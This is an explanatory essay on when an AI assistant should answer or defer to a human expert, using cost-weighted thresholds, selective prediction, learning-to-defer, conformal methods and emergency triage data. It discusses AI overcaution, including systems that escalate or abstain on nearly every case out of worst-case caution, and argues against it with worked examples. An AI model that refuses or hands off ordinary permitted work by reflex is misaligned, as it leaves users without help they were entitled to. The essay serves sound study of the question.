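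As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises towards q but never passes it. High stakes alone therefore never justify deferring to someone less reliable, and they increase the expected loss from doing so. Suppose an assistant is right 97% of the time on a type of question and the available human is right 95% of the time. If L is 100, deferring adds 2 to the expected loss, on top of the hand-over cost. If L is 10,000, it adds 200.

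Yu and colleagues similarly account for the reviewer's mistakes in their river policy. Suppose the model predicts a safe day but puts the chance of a warm one at 2%. With their costs, accepting the prediction has an expected cost of 2. Sending the day to a reviewer who is right 95% of the time has an expected cost of about 1.25, including the reviewer's errors, so the review is worthwhile. If the reviewer is right only 75% of the time, the expected cost of review rises to about 2.24, and accepting the model's prediction is better.

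The threshold should use the human's accuracy, q, on the cases that the assistant hands over, which may be harder than average. In Shaikh's simulation, the smaller and larger models together reached 96% accuracy, compared with 90% for the larger model alone. Shaikh warns readers to give this result no weight, because the simulation made the larger model equally accurate on easy and hard questions. The assistant's own accuracy on the cases it hands over matters just as much. On the days that Yu and colleagues' policy sent for review, the model was right about 93% of the time, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have lowered overall accuracy.

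Users may also ignore a referral. In a made-up example, an assistant tells a hundred homeowners only to consult an engineer, and half of them do. If the other half guess, and are right 70% of the time, the hundred homeowners are right about 85% of the time overall. An assistant that is right 97% of the time would have done better to answer. If it had both recommended an engineer and given its own view of the wall, the homeowners who skipped the visit could have relied on advice that was right 97% of the time. When people often ignore a referral, the assistant should compare its own answer with what users will actually do after being referred.

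### What a human brings besides accuracy

The formula accounts for only one advantage of a human decision-maker, being right more often. People who take over a decision can also do other things, some of which change the values in the formula and some of which it can't represent.

Examination is the easiest advantage to include, because it raises q. An engineer can go upstairs and see which way the joists run, and a doctor can take a blood pressure reading. The assistant may know as much about houses or hearts as they do and still lack the observation that settles the question. A doctor who sees only the same written description as the assistant loses much of this advantage.

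When someone needs treatment, a correct answer may not help on its own. If an assistant correctly tells someone that they are having a heart attack, the person still needs an ambulance. For a problem like this, the assistant's accuracy is almost irrelevant to whether it should refer. Medical thresholds also have to allow for treatments that sometimes fail, and *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's model to include them. A correct referral achieves less when the treatment is less likely to work.

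A professional can also be held responsible for a decision. *The Decision-Analytic Approach to Medical Malpractice Law* (1984) describes how courts judge whether a doctor acted as a "reasonable and prudent" practitioner, partly by weighing costs and benefits, though less precisely than a formula would. If an engineer approves the wall and the ceiling falls, the homeowner can hold the engineer responsible. This can help the homeowner afterwards, but it may only make the ceiling less likely to fall if it makes the engineer more careful.

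Some decisions also require consent. The same 1984 article notes that the law makes doctors responsible for telling patients about the risks of alternative treatments, and the choice among those treatments is the patient's. Likewise, an agent needs permission to permanently delete its user's files, even if it is better than the user at spotting junk.

If these benefits are worth v in total, the assistant should defer when (q − p) × L + v > c. A large enough v can justify deferring to someone less accurate than the assistant. In that case, the reason to defer is the treatment or the consent, and the assistant should be able to say which, because otherwise deferring can become a habit that nobody checks.

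### The wall, the trivia and the ibuprofen

For the three example questions, suppose that a suitable human is right 99% of the time (q = 0.99), that any hand-over carries a loss of 0.5, and, for simplicity, that v is zero. A wrong answer to the trivia question has a loss of 1, which is high for a football fact, and the other losses are relative to that. The ibuprofen loss is an average over healthy adults, most of whom would notice no effect from a mistake. The assistant's assumed accuracy on ibuprofen is probably lower than its accuracy in practice.

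| Question | Loss if wrong (L) | Assistant's accuracy (p) | Gain from deferring, before its cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who refereed the match? | 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 × 1 = 0.39 | Answer |
| Can this wall come out? | 100 | 0.97 | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 | Defer |
| Ibuprofen with food? | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009 | Answer |

Only the wall question is worth deferring, because 2.0 is the only gain larger than 0.5, even though the assistant is most accurate on that question. An assistant that deferred whenever its confidence fell below 95% would instead send the trivia and ibuprofen questions to a human and answer the wall question itself.

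The result for the wall is fairly robust. Deferring would still be right if the loss were only 26 instead of 100, or if the engineer's visit cost three times as much as assumed. The trivia result is less robust, because a loss of 1.3 would be enough to make deferring right. The loss might be that high for a journalist who is about to print the referee's name.

Different facts can also change the choice. If the homeowner shares the engineer's drawings, the assistant's accuracy may rise to 0.99, and a visit adds nothing. If the person asking about ibuprofen has a stomach ulcer, the loss might be 20 instead of 0.1. The gain becomes 1.8, and a pharmacist is worth consulting.

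### How well can anyone estimate the stakes?

One objection is that these numbers are invented. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their model treats costs as known and fixed, when in practice they may be uncertain or depend on context. An assistant usually can't see the house and may not know whether anyone sleeps upstairs.

Medicine gives some reason to take the objection seriously. de Rooij and colleagues reviewed attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis at which doctors should start treatment. Calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put it at around 2% to 3%, but when asked directly, most physicians gave a figure between 20% and 50%. In a Rwandan survey of 28 health professionals, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%, while the threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%. Adding financial cost and regret raised the calculated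 threshold only to 11.9%.

One explanation is that clinicians mind a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than a death from untreated disease. Whether that is a mistake or a legitimate value is debatable. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that some of the gap between calculated thresholds and medical practice comes from applying the formula to problems it doesn't fit. For example, if a disease is defined by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot, the calculation can count the same harm twice.

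Still, a rough estimate is often enough. Suppose nobody can say whether a missed emergency is 5 or 20 times as bad as a needless trip. The threshold for sending a user to hospital then lies between about 5% and 17%. A user with a 40% chance of an emergency should go either way, and a user with a 1% chance needn't. The disagreement matters only for cases in between, where a wrong choice does less harm on average. For example, if the true ratio is 10 and the assistant uses 5, it will fail to refer a user with a 12% chance of an emergency. On average, the harm from not referring that user exceeds the harm from referring them by about a third of a needless trip.

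People also seem better at ranking stakes than at measuring them. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, clinicians decided what to do about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. They adjusted to the stakes without quantifying them, and their choices implied a treatment threshold of about 80% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one.

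A rule that leaves out stakes still implies an estimate of them. An agent that escalates whenever its confidence is below 80% acts as though every mistake is five times as bad as an interruption, whether it is picking a font or sending a contract. A rough guess about the particular task may be more accurate than that fixed ratio.

The probabilities are another source of error. A threshold works as intended only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a steady bias has the same effect as moving the threshold. If an agent is meant to act at 75% but overrates its accuracy by ten percentage points, it will act when its true accuracy is only 65%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each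 category of answer.

According to Shaikh, when the threshold is set at its break-even value, the average extra cost from errors in p is at most L times the average error. An error of two percentage points adds at most 0.002 on the ibuprofen question but up to 2 on the wall, as much as the whole gain from calling an engineer. When the stakes are high, the assistant therefore needs better probabilities as well as a stricter threshold. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities for emergencies. To correct for this, they suggest that a hospital choose its cost ratio, take a set of cases that experts have already reviewed, and find the cut-off on the model's own scale that would have cost least. This works as long as the model still ranks riskier patients above safer ones.

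### Reasoning from the worst case

Someone could object that an assistant using this method to plan for the worst would defer on every question, because almost any question has a terrible possible outcome. The person asking about ibuprofen might have an undiagnosed ulcer, and the trivia question might settle a bet between two violent men.

The expected-cost rule avoids this because it multiplies each harm by its probability, so a disaster isn't treated as certain just because it is possible. Suppose that one wrong answer in a million about ibuprofen leads to a death, and that a death counts as 100,000 on the scale in the table. This adds 0.1 to the average loss, doubling it to 0.2, and the gain from deferring is still only 0.018. The rare disaster still counts, and if it were a thousand times more likely, the assistant should refer the user.

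Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, a formal version of worst-case reasoning in statistics, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". A person who follows it acts as if any option they choose will lead to its worst outcome.

Minimax does not clearly favour deferring either. If the assistant answers the question about the wall, the worst outcome is a collapse, a loss of 100. If it defers, the worst outcome is that the engineer is also wrong and the floor collapses anyway, a loss of 100 plus 0.5 for the hand-over. Strict worst-case reasoning therefore favours answering, which avoids the extra 0.5. It favours deferring everything only if one assumes the assistant performs at its worst and the human at their best.

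Jeffrey conceded that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but admitted having no account of when. It may be wise when nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. Yu and colleagues use a limited rule of this kind. If a day's measurements look unlike the model's training data, their policy treats the chance of error as at least 50%, whatever the model's own estimate. When they tried the policy at ten other river stations, this check flagged every case, so every case went to a reviewer. The policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewer was perfect and had unlimited time. Such caution can be reasonable for a few unfamiliar cases, but applying it to everything depends on humans who make no mistakes and always have time to review.

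### Leaving the values to the user

The last objection is that an assistant should not weigh these costs itself. On this view, it should report that the wall has a 3% chance of being load-bearing and let the homeowner decide whether that risk is too high. This is Jeffrey's objection to Rudner, applied to an assistant.

Jeffrey's argument starts from a batch of polio vaccine that, according to tests, very probably contains no live virus. Whether a scientist should accept that the batch is safe depends on its use, since a probability high enough for inoculating pet monkeys may be too low for inoculating children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis therefore can't serve both the vet and the physician. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then get the wrong answer. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both of them the probability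 and let each apply their own values.

Rudner argued that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others. But he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and acknowledged that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

The debate has moved somewhat towards Rudner's view when it comes to people who give advice. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's reasoning was flawed but defends his conclusion for science advisers, partly by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. An assistant faces a practical version of the problem. If its estimates for the wall range from 1% to 6% depending on how it weighs the clues, it has to choose one figure to give or give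 the whole range. If it uses words instead, "probably fine" and "I can't rule it out" can describe the same estimate but lead to different decisions.

Jeffrey's example also supports the opposite conclusion for assistants. His scientist publishes a result without knowing who will use it, but an assistant is normally talking to one person about one action and can ask whether the vaccine is for a child or a monkey. Jeffrey allowed a second solution, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each use. That would be impractical for someone writing a journal article, but it is how an assistant usually works.

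Reporting probabilities is still a good idea when the user has time to think and knows what could go wrong. A homeowner who is told "3%" but not that the floor above could collapse doesn't have enough information to decide. Someone with chest pain shouldn't have to work out what to do from a probability.

The formula can also include the user's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. Suppose a disease would seriously injure 40% of the people who have it, treatment halves that risk, and treatment seriously injures 2% of the people who take it. If the patient minds both injuries equally, treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease passes 10%, which is the 2% risk from treatment divided by the 20-point reduction in risk from the disease. If they mind an injury from treatment twice as much,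 the threshold doubles to 20%. An assistant could make the same adjustment for a user who dreads hospitals, if it explains the risk first.

When the user hasn't stated any priorities, Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system ask about them or apply a clearly stated default that puts safety first. Stating the default lets people object to it. The assistant could tell the homeowner that it recommends an engineer even at a 3% risk because a collapse could kill someone, and the homeowner could reply that the house is empty and due for demolition. The homeowner couldn't waive the risk so easily if tenants lived upstairs.

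## Machine-learning methods for abstaining and deferring

The threshold formulas take the probability of a mistake as given, but a developer has to get that probability from a model, which may be overconfident and may have learned nothing about the human who would take over. Machine-learning researchers have worked on this problem since Chow's 1970 paper. Most of their methods are for classifiers, which pick an answer from a fixed list, so the methods need some adaptation to work for an assistant that writes free text.

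### Selective prediction

A selective predictor answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, describe it as a pair of functions. The predictor f produces an answer for every case x. The selection function s equals 1 if the system should give that answer and 0 if it should abstain, usually by comparing a confidence score with a cut-off. Two numbers describe how the pair performs:

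coverage = P(s(X) = 1)

risk = E[loss(f(X), Y) | s(X) = 1]

Y denotes the correct answer. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself, and risk is the average loss on those cases. If every mistake counts as a loss of 1, risk is the error rate on answered cases.

A stricter cut-off lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve, which *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), plots risk against coverage. In an invented example, an assistant gets 1,000 questions and would answer 100 wrongly. A developer ranks the questions by the assistant's confidence and lets it answer only those at the top.

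| Questions answered | Coverage | Mistakes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 5 | 1% |
| 700 | 70% | 14 | 2% |
| 900 | 90% | 45 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 10% |

A developer who can tolerate a 2% error rate would hand over 300 questions to a human. That removes 86 of the 100 mistakes, but the other 214 questions handed over are ones the assistant would have got right.

The shape of the curve depends on discrimination, which is how well the score ranks riskier cases above safer ones. With a random score, the risk would stay at 10% however few questions the assistant answered. A better score can therefore help as much as a better model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared ways of measuring uncertainty in models that screen eye images for disease. For glaucoma, ranking images by the model's top probability gave an error rate of 14.5% at 90% coverage. Test-time augmentation, which runs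 the model on several altered copies of each image, lowered it to 10.8%.

Decision models assign a probability to each option on a list instead of writing an answer, which makes it easy to set a cut-off. On a hard task, however, a strict cut-off can leave the model answering very few cases. *MedJev* (2026) presents a decision model for medical images that was right on 62.33% of test cases when it answered all of them, and on 92.67% when it answered only the 14.4% of cases it was most confident about. Reaching the higher accuracy would mean referring more than 85% of cases to a clinician.

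When language models state their confidence as a number, they give many cases the same high score. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) tested a diagnostic agent on 551 cases, with a target of 98% of accepted cases passing. Using stated probabilities, the agent could accept between about 40% and 60% of cases, depending only on the order of the tied cases. Using a score for whether the agent had enough evidence gave a single figure, 59.53%. When the agent accepted the half of cases with the highest evidence scores, 98.91% of them passed, and 96.59% of all misdiagnoses went to a clinician.

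Coverage also depends on what counts as a case. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) used models to answer 25 questions about each report. One model reached 99.3% accuracy when a human checked every answer with a probability below 0.95, which was only 40% of the answers. But at any cut-off from 0.8 upwards, at least 89% of the reports had an answer that needed checking. If the human has to read the whole report to check one answer, the saving is much smaller than the 40% figure suggests.

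Two systems' error rates are hard to compare when the systems answer different cases. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tested three ways of assessing job interview answers. The first method rated 71.30% of the answers and disagreed with the reference assessment on 1.95% of those, while the last rated 92.59% and disagreed on 4.50%. The first may not have been more accurate, since it could have achieved its lower error rate just by leaving out the difficult answers.

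### Why a 2% error rate can be unsafe

Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to an assistant. It refers the 300 it is least sure about and tells the other 700 that they don't need urgent care. Fourteen of those 700 are having an emergency, so the error rate on answered cases is 2%, as in the table, and every error is a missed emergency.

Another assistant has the same coverage and error rate, answering 700 people and making 14 mistakes, but each of its mistakes sends someone with indigestion to hospital. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless trip, the first assistant's 14 missed emergencies do as much harm as 140 needless trips, compared with 14 for the second assistant.

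A rule that defers when a model's confidence is low hands over ambiguous cases, but it can easily miss dangerous cases that the model confidently misclassifies. When emergencies are rare, a model can be very accurate by treating every case as ordinary, and it may be most confident about the cases that look most ordinary. These can include emergencies, such as a heart attack that feels like heartburn.

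The loss used to define risk doesn't have to be 1 for every mistake, so it can be larger for more harmful ones. If a missed emergency counts as 10 and a needless trip as 1, the first assistant's risk is 0.2 and the second's is 0.02. The developer can then choose the cut-off from a curve that reflects harm, or set a separate cut-off for each answer, as in the river policy.

### Learning to defer

Selective prediction measures mistakes only on the cases the system answers, so it leaves out what happens to the rest. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, also counts the human's mistakes. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, write the loss on each case as

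1[model is wrong], if the system answers;

α × 1[expert is wrong] + δ, if it defers.

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The penalty for consulting the expert is δ, and α is the weight given to the expert's mistakes. With α = 1, the best policy for a given model is to defer when p < q − δ, where p is the model's chance of being right and q is the expert's. This is the earlier rule for a fallible human, with a loss of 1 for every mistake. According to Pugnana and colleagues, most of the literature sets δ to zero, which ignores the demand on the expert's time.

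Accounting for the human's mistakes can change which cases a system hands over. Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions about plumbing and 100 about wiring, and the available human has time to answer 100. The assistant is right 80% of the time on plumbing and 90% on wiring, while the human is right 70% of the time on plumbing and 99% on wiring. A rule based only on the assistant's confidence would hand over the plumbing questions, where the assistant is less sure, and the number of correct answers would fall from 170 to 160. If the system had also learned how accurate the human was on each subject, it would hand over the wiring questions, and the total would rise to 179.

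A developer can't train a system on this loss directly. Training normally adjusts a model's parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the loss. This loss changes only when a decision flips, so a small adjustment usually has no effect on it and doesn't show which direction is better. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. Madras and colleagues replaced each count of mistakes with cross-entropy, which falls gradually as the probability assigned to the correct answer rises.

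Minimising a surrogate is useful only if it also leads to good decisions. A surrogate is consistent if the real loss approaches its minimum as the surrogate approaches its own. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) constructed such a surrogate by treating the choice as a classification problem in which options with lower losses get more weight. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for this construction. If the surrogate is u above its minimum and no option's loss exceeds C, the real loss is at most 2√(C × u) above its own minimum. With C = 1, a surrogate within 0.01 of its minimum guarantees only that the real loss is within 0.2 of its minimum. The guarantee is useful in the limit but can be loose for an actual trained system.

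Newer work drops the assumption of a single expert who is always available. Montreuil and colleagues consider several experts with different fees, along with paid sources of advice that an expert can consult. Because the same information may help one expert and be useless to another, the system picks the expert and the source together, before seeing the advice. They also show that a natural-looking surrogate loss can get this choice wrong. Suppose one expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. A surrogate that multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice can prefer the second expert, because it counts the first expert's high expected cost with advice even though that option would never be used.

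Standard training methods are expensive because they need every expert's answer on every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one expert about each case, and asks more often where the remaining candidate policies disagree. The paper reports the same accuracy as the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the queries. This reduction matters more when the experts are doctors than when they are larger models.

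The most relevant extension for assistants may be Learning to Ask, in which the model receives information from the expert instead of handing over the decision. Pugnana and colleagues, who propose it, give an example with four possible diagnoses. The model has one fact about the patient, such as a pattern in the vital signs, and the doctor has another, such as the patient's own account. Each fact rules out two of the diagnoses, so either party alone is right half the time, and so is any system that chooses between them. A decision based on both facts would always be right. If the expert has time for only a tenth of cases, the best policy is to ask about the tenth in which the answer is expected to reduce the loss most.

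This resembles the clarifying question discussed earlier, except that it goes to the expert instead of the user.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods replace a single answer with a set of answers, and guarantee how often the set will include the right one. A developer takes some cases with known answers and records how much probability the model gave to the right answer in each. If it gave the right answer at least 30% in nine cases out of ten, the developer can keep every answer with a probability of 30% or more. About 90% of the resulting sets will contain the truth, however badly calibrated the model is, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. (The exact method adds a small correction for the number of cases.)

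The system handles a case itself only if the set contains exactly one answer. If the model gives "not urgent" 95% and "urgent" 5%, the set contains only "not urgent", and the system acts on it. If the split is 60% to 40%, the set contains both answers and the case goes to a human. The case also goes to a human if the set is empty, which can happen with a stricter cut-off.

The guarantee holds on average, so it has the same problem as the 2% error rate. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested conformal methods on 15 public datasets, each with a rare outcome that matters more, such as fraud or malignant tumours. In the truck dataset, 1.7% of records are component failures, so a method with a 90% target can miss all of them and still use less than a fifth of its permitted errors. With some models, the prediction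 sets included the right answer for only 0.8% of the failures. Across all the datasets, the average for the rare outcome was 30.5%.

The remedy, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to set a separate cut-off for each outcome, using only past cases with that outcome. It raised the average for rare outcomes to 92.2%, but it also raised the share of cases that went to a human from 12.5% to 38.3%.

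Singh and colleagues then assigned a cost of 10 to a missed case, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a human review. The cost-controlled version of their method had an average cost of 0.313 per case, which they report as a saving of 38.6% over a model that uses the best threshold for those costs and never defers. That figure is doubtful because it relies on an average cost of 0.510 for the comparison model, while the paper's summary table gives 0.340, which would make the saving about 8%. They also say that one way of calibrating the probabilities reduced the number of deferrals, but their table shows an increase.

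Their formula for when review pays is more useful than the headline saving:

break-even review cost = (cost of mistakes without deferral − cost of automated mistakes with deferral) / share of cases deferred

The summary table gives 0.340 for the first cost, 0.143 for the second under the Mondrian method, and 38.3% for the share deferred. Those costs appear to exclude the cost of the reviews. If so, a review is worthwhile when it costs less than about 0.51, or about half as much as a false alarm. In the study, this break-even point rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a missed case rose from 5 to 50.

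Human error reduces the benefit of deferring, because missing a rare case adds the full cost of 10 to the cost of the review. Singh and colleagues found that deferring still saved money under their standard settings when reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. They assumed a constant error rate, but acknowledge that tired reviewers make more mistakes. They also warn that the cut-off for a very rare outcome is unreliable when the calibration data contain only a few examples of it. All their tasks had two possible outcomes and used tabular data, so the results may not carry over to conversations.

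*BARS* (2026) describes a result showing that any conformal method must abstain on a fixed share of cases if the model's error rate is too high. A developer who demands a strong guarantee from a weak model will get a system that refers most cases to a human.

### A cost-aware rule for content moderation

Many times a day, moderators of online content must choose whether to trust a model or pay for a review. In the moderation study mentioned earlier, where a review cost 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, *LLM Performance Predictors* used a small second model to make that choice. The second model estimates whether the language model's decision is correct, using the probabilities of the possible labels, the language model's stated confidence, and two labels for cases the language model can't settle. One label means evidence is missing, for example because a video frame is unclear, and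 the other means the moderation policy doesn't cover the case. A senior reviewer can deal with the first problem, but the second requires changing the policy.

The researchers tried a range of cut-offs on held-out data and kept the one with the lowest cost. The best values were near 0.5, although the formula gives 0.36 for those costs. This gap suggests that the second model's scores weren't true probabilities, and it is a good reason to set cut-offs from data when data are available.

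On English text, the method reduced GPT-4o mini's expected cost to $38, from $132 under the best simple confidence rule, and cut escalations from 331 to 148. The confidence rule was more expensive than never escalating, which would have cost $127, because it added the cost of reviewing so many correct decisions.

The new method's results on video were uneven. GPT-4o mini's cost fell from $37 to $22, but Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's was $45, more than the $42 it would have cost to never escalate. These are older models, and a stronger one would probably need fewer reviews. Comparing a deferral system with never escalating is still a useful check, and a developer who reports only an improvement over other deferral rules can hide that the system does worse than never escalating.

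The rule accounts for costs but only loosely for consequences, because it assigns the same cost to every mistake. The researchers estimated that cost from the business a platform loses when customers leave. A missed threat of violence therefore counts the same as a missed cigarette. The researchers list this as a limitation, since real costs vary with severity.

### Confidence targets

All of these methods apply a rule after a model has produced an answer or a score. Developers can also train a model to abstain. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes deferral, which an application imposes using any threshold, from explicit abstention, where "I don't know" is one of the model's possible answers. Whether a model abstains in this second way depends on what its training rewarded.

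OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, argues that training and testing have mostly rewarded guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure can only gain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions of a test and scoring answers to match:

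- a right answer earns 1 point;
- "I don't know" earns 0;
- a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points.

If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) points. This is above zero exactly when p > t, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence is above the target, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. This is the escalation rule in the form of an exam, where abstaining earns 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer earns 1 / (1 − t) points less.

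The scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini was slightly better, but with a target of 50%, it would score −51 points per hundred questions, compared with −4 for the newer model.

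A single confidence target for a whole test ignores how the consequences of a wrong answer differ between questions. A test designer could set the target at 50% for football trivia and 99% for load-bearing walls, but somebody has to decide which questions get which target. Scoring "I don't know" as zero is a harder problem. Abstaining is neutral for a trivia question, but if someone describes a heart attack, a bare "I don't know" could be as harmful as a wrong answer. A test for emergencies would therefore have to reward sending the person to a doctor and penalise merely abstaining.

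Later work adds a human whom the model can consult. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) lets a model either answer or consult an expert, and the prompt states the expert's accuracy and the penalty for consulting. As the title indicates, models don't reliably choose the option with the higher expected score.

### What these methods assume

All these methods need someone to supply the costs. Singh and colleagues used the same ratio of 10 to 1 for malignant tumours, unpaid credit cards and people who might open a savings account, which is convenient for a benchmark but can't be right for all of them. A hospital or an insurer can estimate its own costs, but a general assistant would have to make a new estimate for almost every conversation.

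They also need new cases to resemble the old ones and the model to stay the same. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), researchers set a cut-off for rejecting hazardous actions, trained the model further, and kept the old cut-off. Wrongful rejections rose from 1.7% to about 13%. Choosing a new cut-off removed this increase, which is easy to do for someone who has labelled cases and knows that the model has changed. A company that builds an app on somebody else's model may have no labelled cases and may not know about the change.

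The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of the expert's accuracy on the cases handed over. A moderation team can check its reviewers' decisions, but reviewers improve, tire and leave. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines this problem. These methods suit escalation within an organisation better than referral to people outside it, because an assistant that tells a homeowner to call an engineer has no record of how often that engineer is right.

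## Error rates in human triage

Emergency medicine has records of how often people get deferral decisions wrong. Nurses and paramedics sort patients by urgency before diagnosis, and hospital records later show what care many of those patients needed. Their error rates are a natural comparison for an AI assistant's, but the rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an error and whom they include.

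### How a nurse sorts by consequence

The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of American emergency departments use the index (ESI). The ESI has five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and a nurse assigns a level by answering up to four questions in a fixed order.

Suppose a man having chemotherapy walks in with a cough and a temperature of 38.5°C. Question A is whether he needs immediate life-saving treatment, such as help with breathing, and he doesn't. Question B is whether he is at high risk, which includes whether he could easily get worse or may have a condition that needs treatment quickly. Chemotherapy weakens the immune system, so an infection could become dangerous within hours. The nurse assigns level 2 and stops there, without knowing which infection he has or whether it is serious.

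If the same man were otherwise healthy, the answer to B would probably be no. The nurse would then estimate how many types of resource he would need (question C). A blood test and a chest X-ray are two types, which puts him at level 3. One type would mean level 4, and none would mean level 5. Finally, the nurse checks his vital signs (question D) and considers a more urgent level if his pulse is above 100, his breathing rate is above 20 breaths a minute or his blood oxygen is below 92%.

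Question B is about what could happen, so a patient's urgency can differ from how ill they feel. A health worker who has just been pricked by a used needle may feel well but belongs at level 2 because preventive drugs have to start soon. Someone with a broken ankle may be in terrible pain but able to wait if the nerves and blood supply are intact. If a patient is confused and nobody knows their history, the nurse should assume the confusion is new and choose level 2.

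Question B is also hard to answer well. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which nurses answered it correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 59% for ESI levels overall in other studies.

The 2023 edition removed wording about bed space from question B, because nurses in crowded departments had been choosing levels to fit the beds available. The nurses had a reason to do this, since a false alarm does more harm when the department is full. But the Association wants the level to record the patient's risk, even if a level 2 patient then has to wait for a bed.

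### A standard that tolerates false alarms

Paramedics make a similar decision when they choose between a trauma centre, which has the staff and equipment for serious injuries, and an ordinary hospital. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients*, give the targets for American trauma systems. These systems should take no more than 5% of seriously injured patients to an ordinary hospital, and no more than 35% of other patients to a trauma centre.

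The targets allow fewer misses than needless trips because a miss can be fatal, while a needless trip mostly wastes scarce resources. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if they went to a top-level trauma centre.

The 5% target comes from the American College of Surgeons. Other papers repeat it but report different College limits on over-triage. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* gives 25–30%, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* gives up to 50%.

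The American College of Surgeons also sets rules for when a hospital must call its full trauma team. Its *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025) lists eight mandatory triggers. One is a gunshot wound to the neck, chest or abdomen, so a patient shot in the chest gets the full team even if they are talking normally. Another is the emergency physician's discretion, which covers dangers the other triggers miss.

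### What the percentages are percentages of

A single set of decisions can produce very different error rates. *Undertriage of major trauma patients at a university hospital* gives a full count for a Norwegian hospital in 2013:

| | Severely injured | Not severely injured |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma team called | 85 | 284 |
| Trauma team not called | 10 | 30,065 |

The hospital failed to call the team for 10 of 95 severely injured patients (10.5%), but those 10 were only 0.03% of all patients who didn't get the team. Similarly, 284 calls (77% of the total) were needless, but the hospital called the team for less than 1% of patients without severe injuries.

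The choice of denominator can decide whether a hospital appears to meet the standard. In a Swedish study, *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, 50 severely injured patients didn't get a full trauma team under the old criteria. They made up 4.8% of all patients who didn't get a full team, which appears to meet the standard, but 53.8% of all severely injured patients.

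The 35% limit has the same ambiguity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 injured people have serious injuries, and paramedics miss five. Newgard and colleagues define over-triage as a share of the people with lesser injuries, so the limit allows 315 needless trips to trauma centres. If over-triage were a share of the people taken there, the limit would allow only about 51.

### What cost ratio the standard implies

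The targets imply only a range for how much worse a miss is than a needless trip. In the example, a system that exactly meets them has five misses and 315 needless trips. Taking nobody to a trauma centre would cause 95 more misses and avoid 315 needless trips, or about 3.3 trips per extra miss. Taking everybody would prevent the five misses but add 585 needless trips, or 117 per miss prevented. Anyone who prefers the targets to both extremes must therefore think a miss is between about 3.3 and 117 times as bad as a needless trip.

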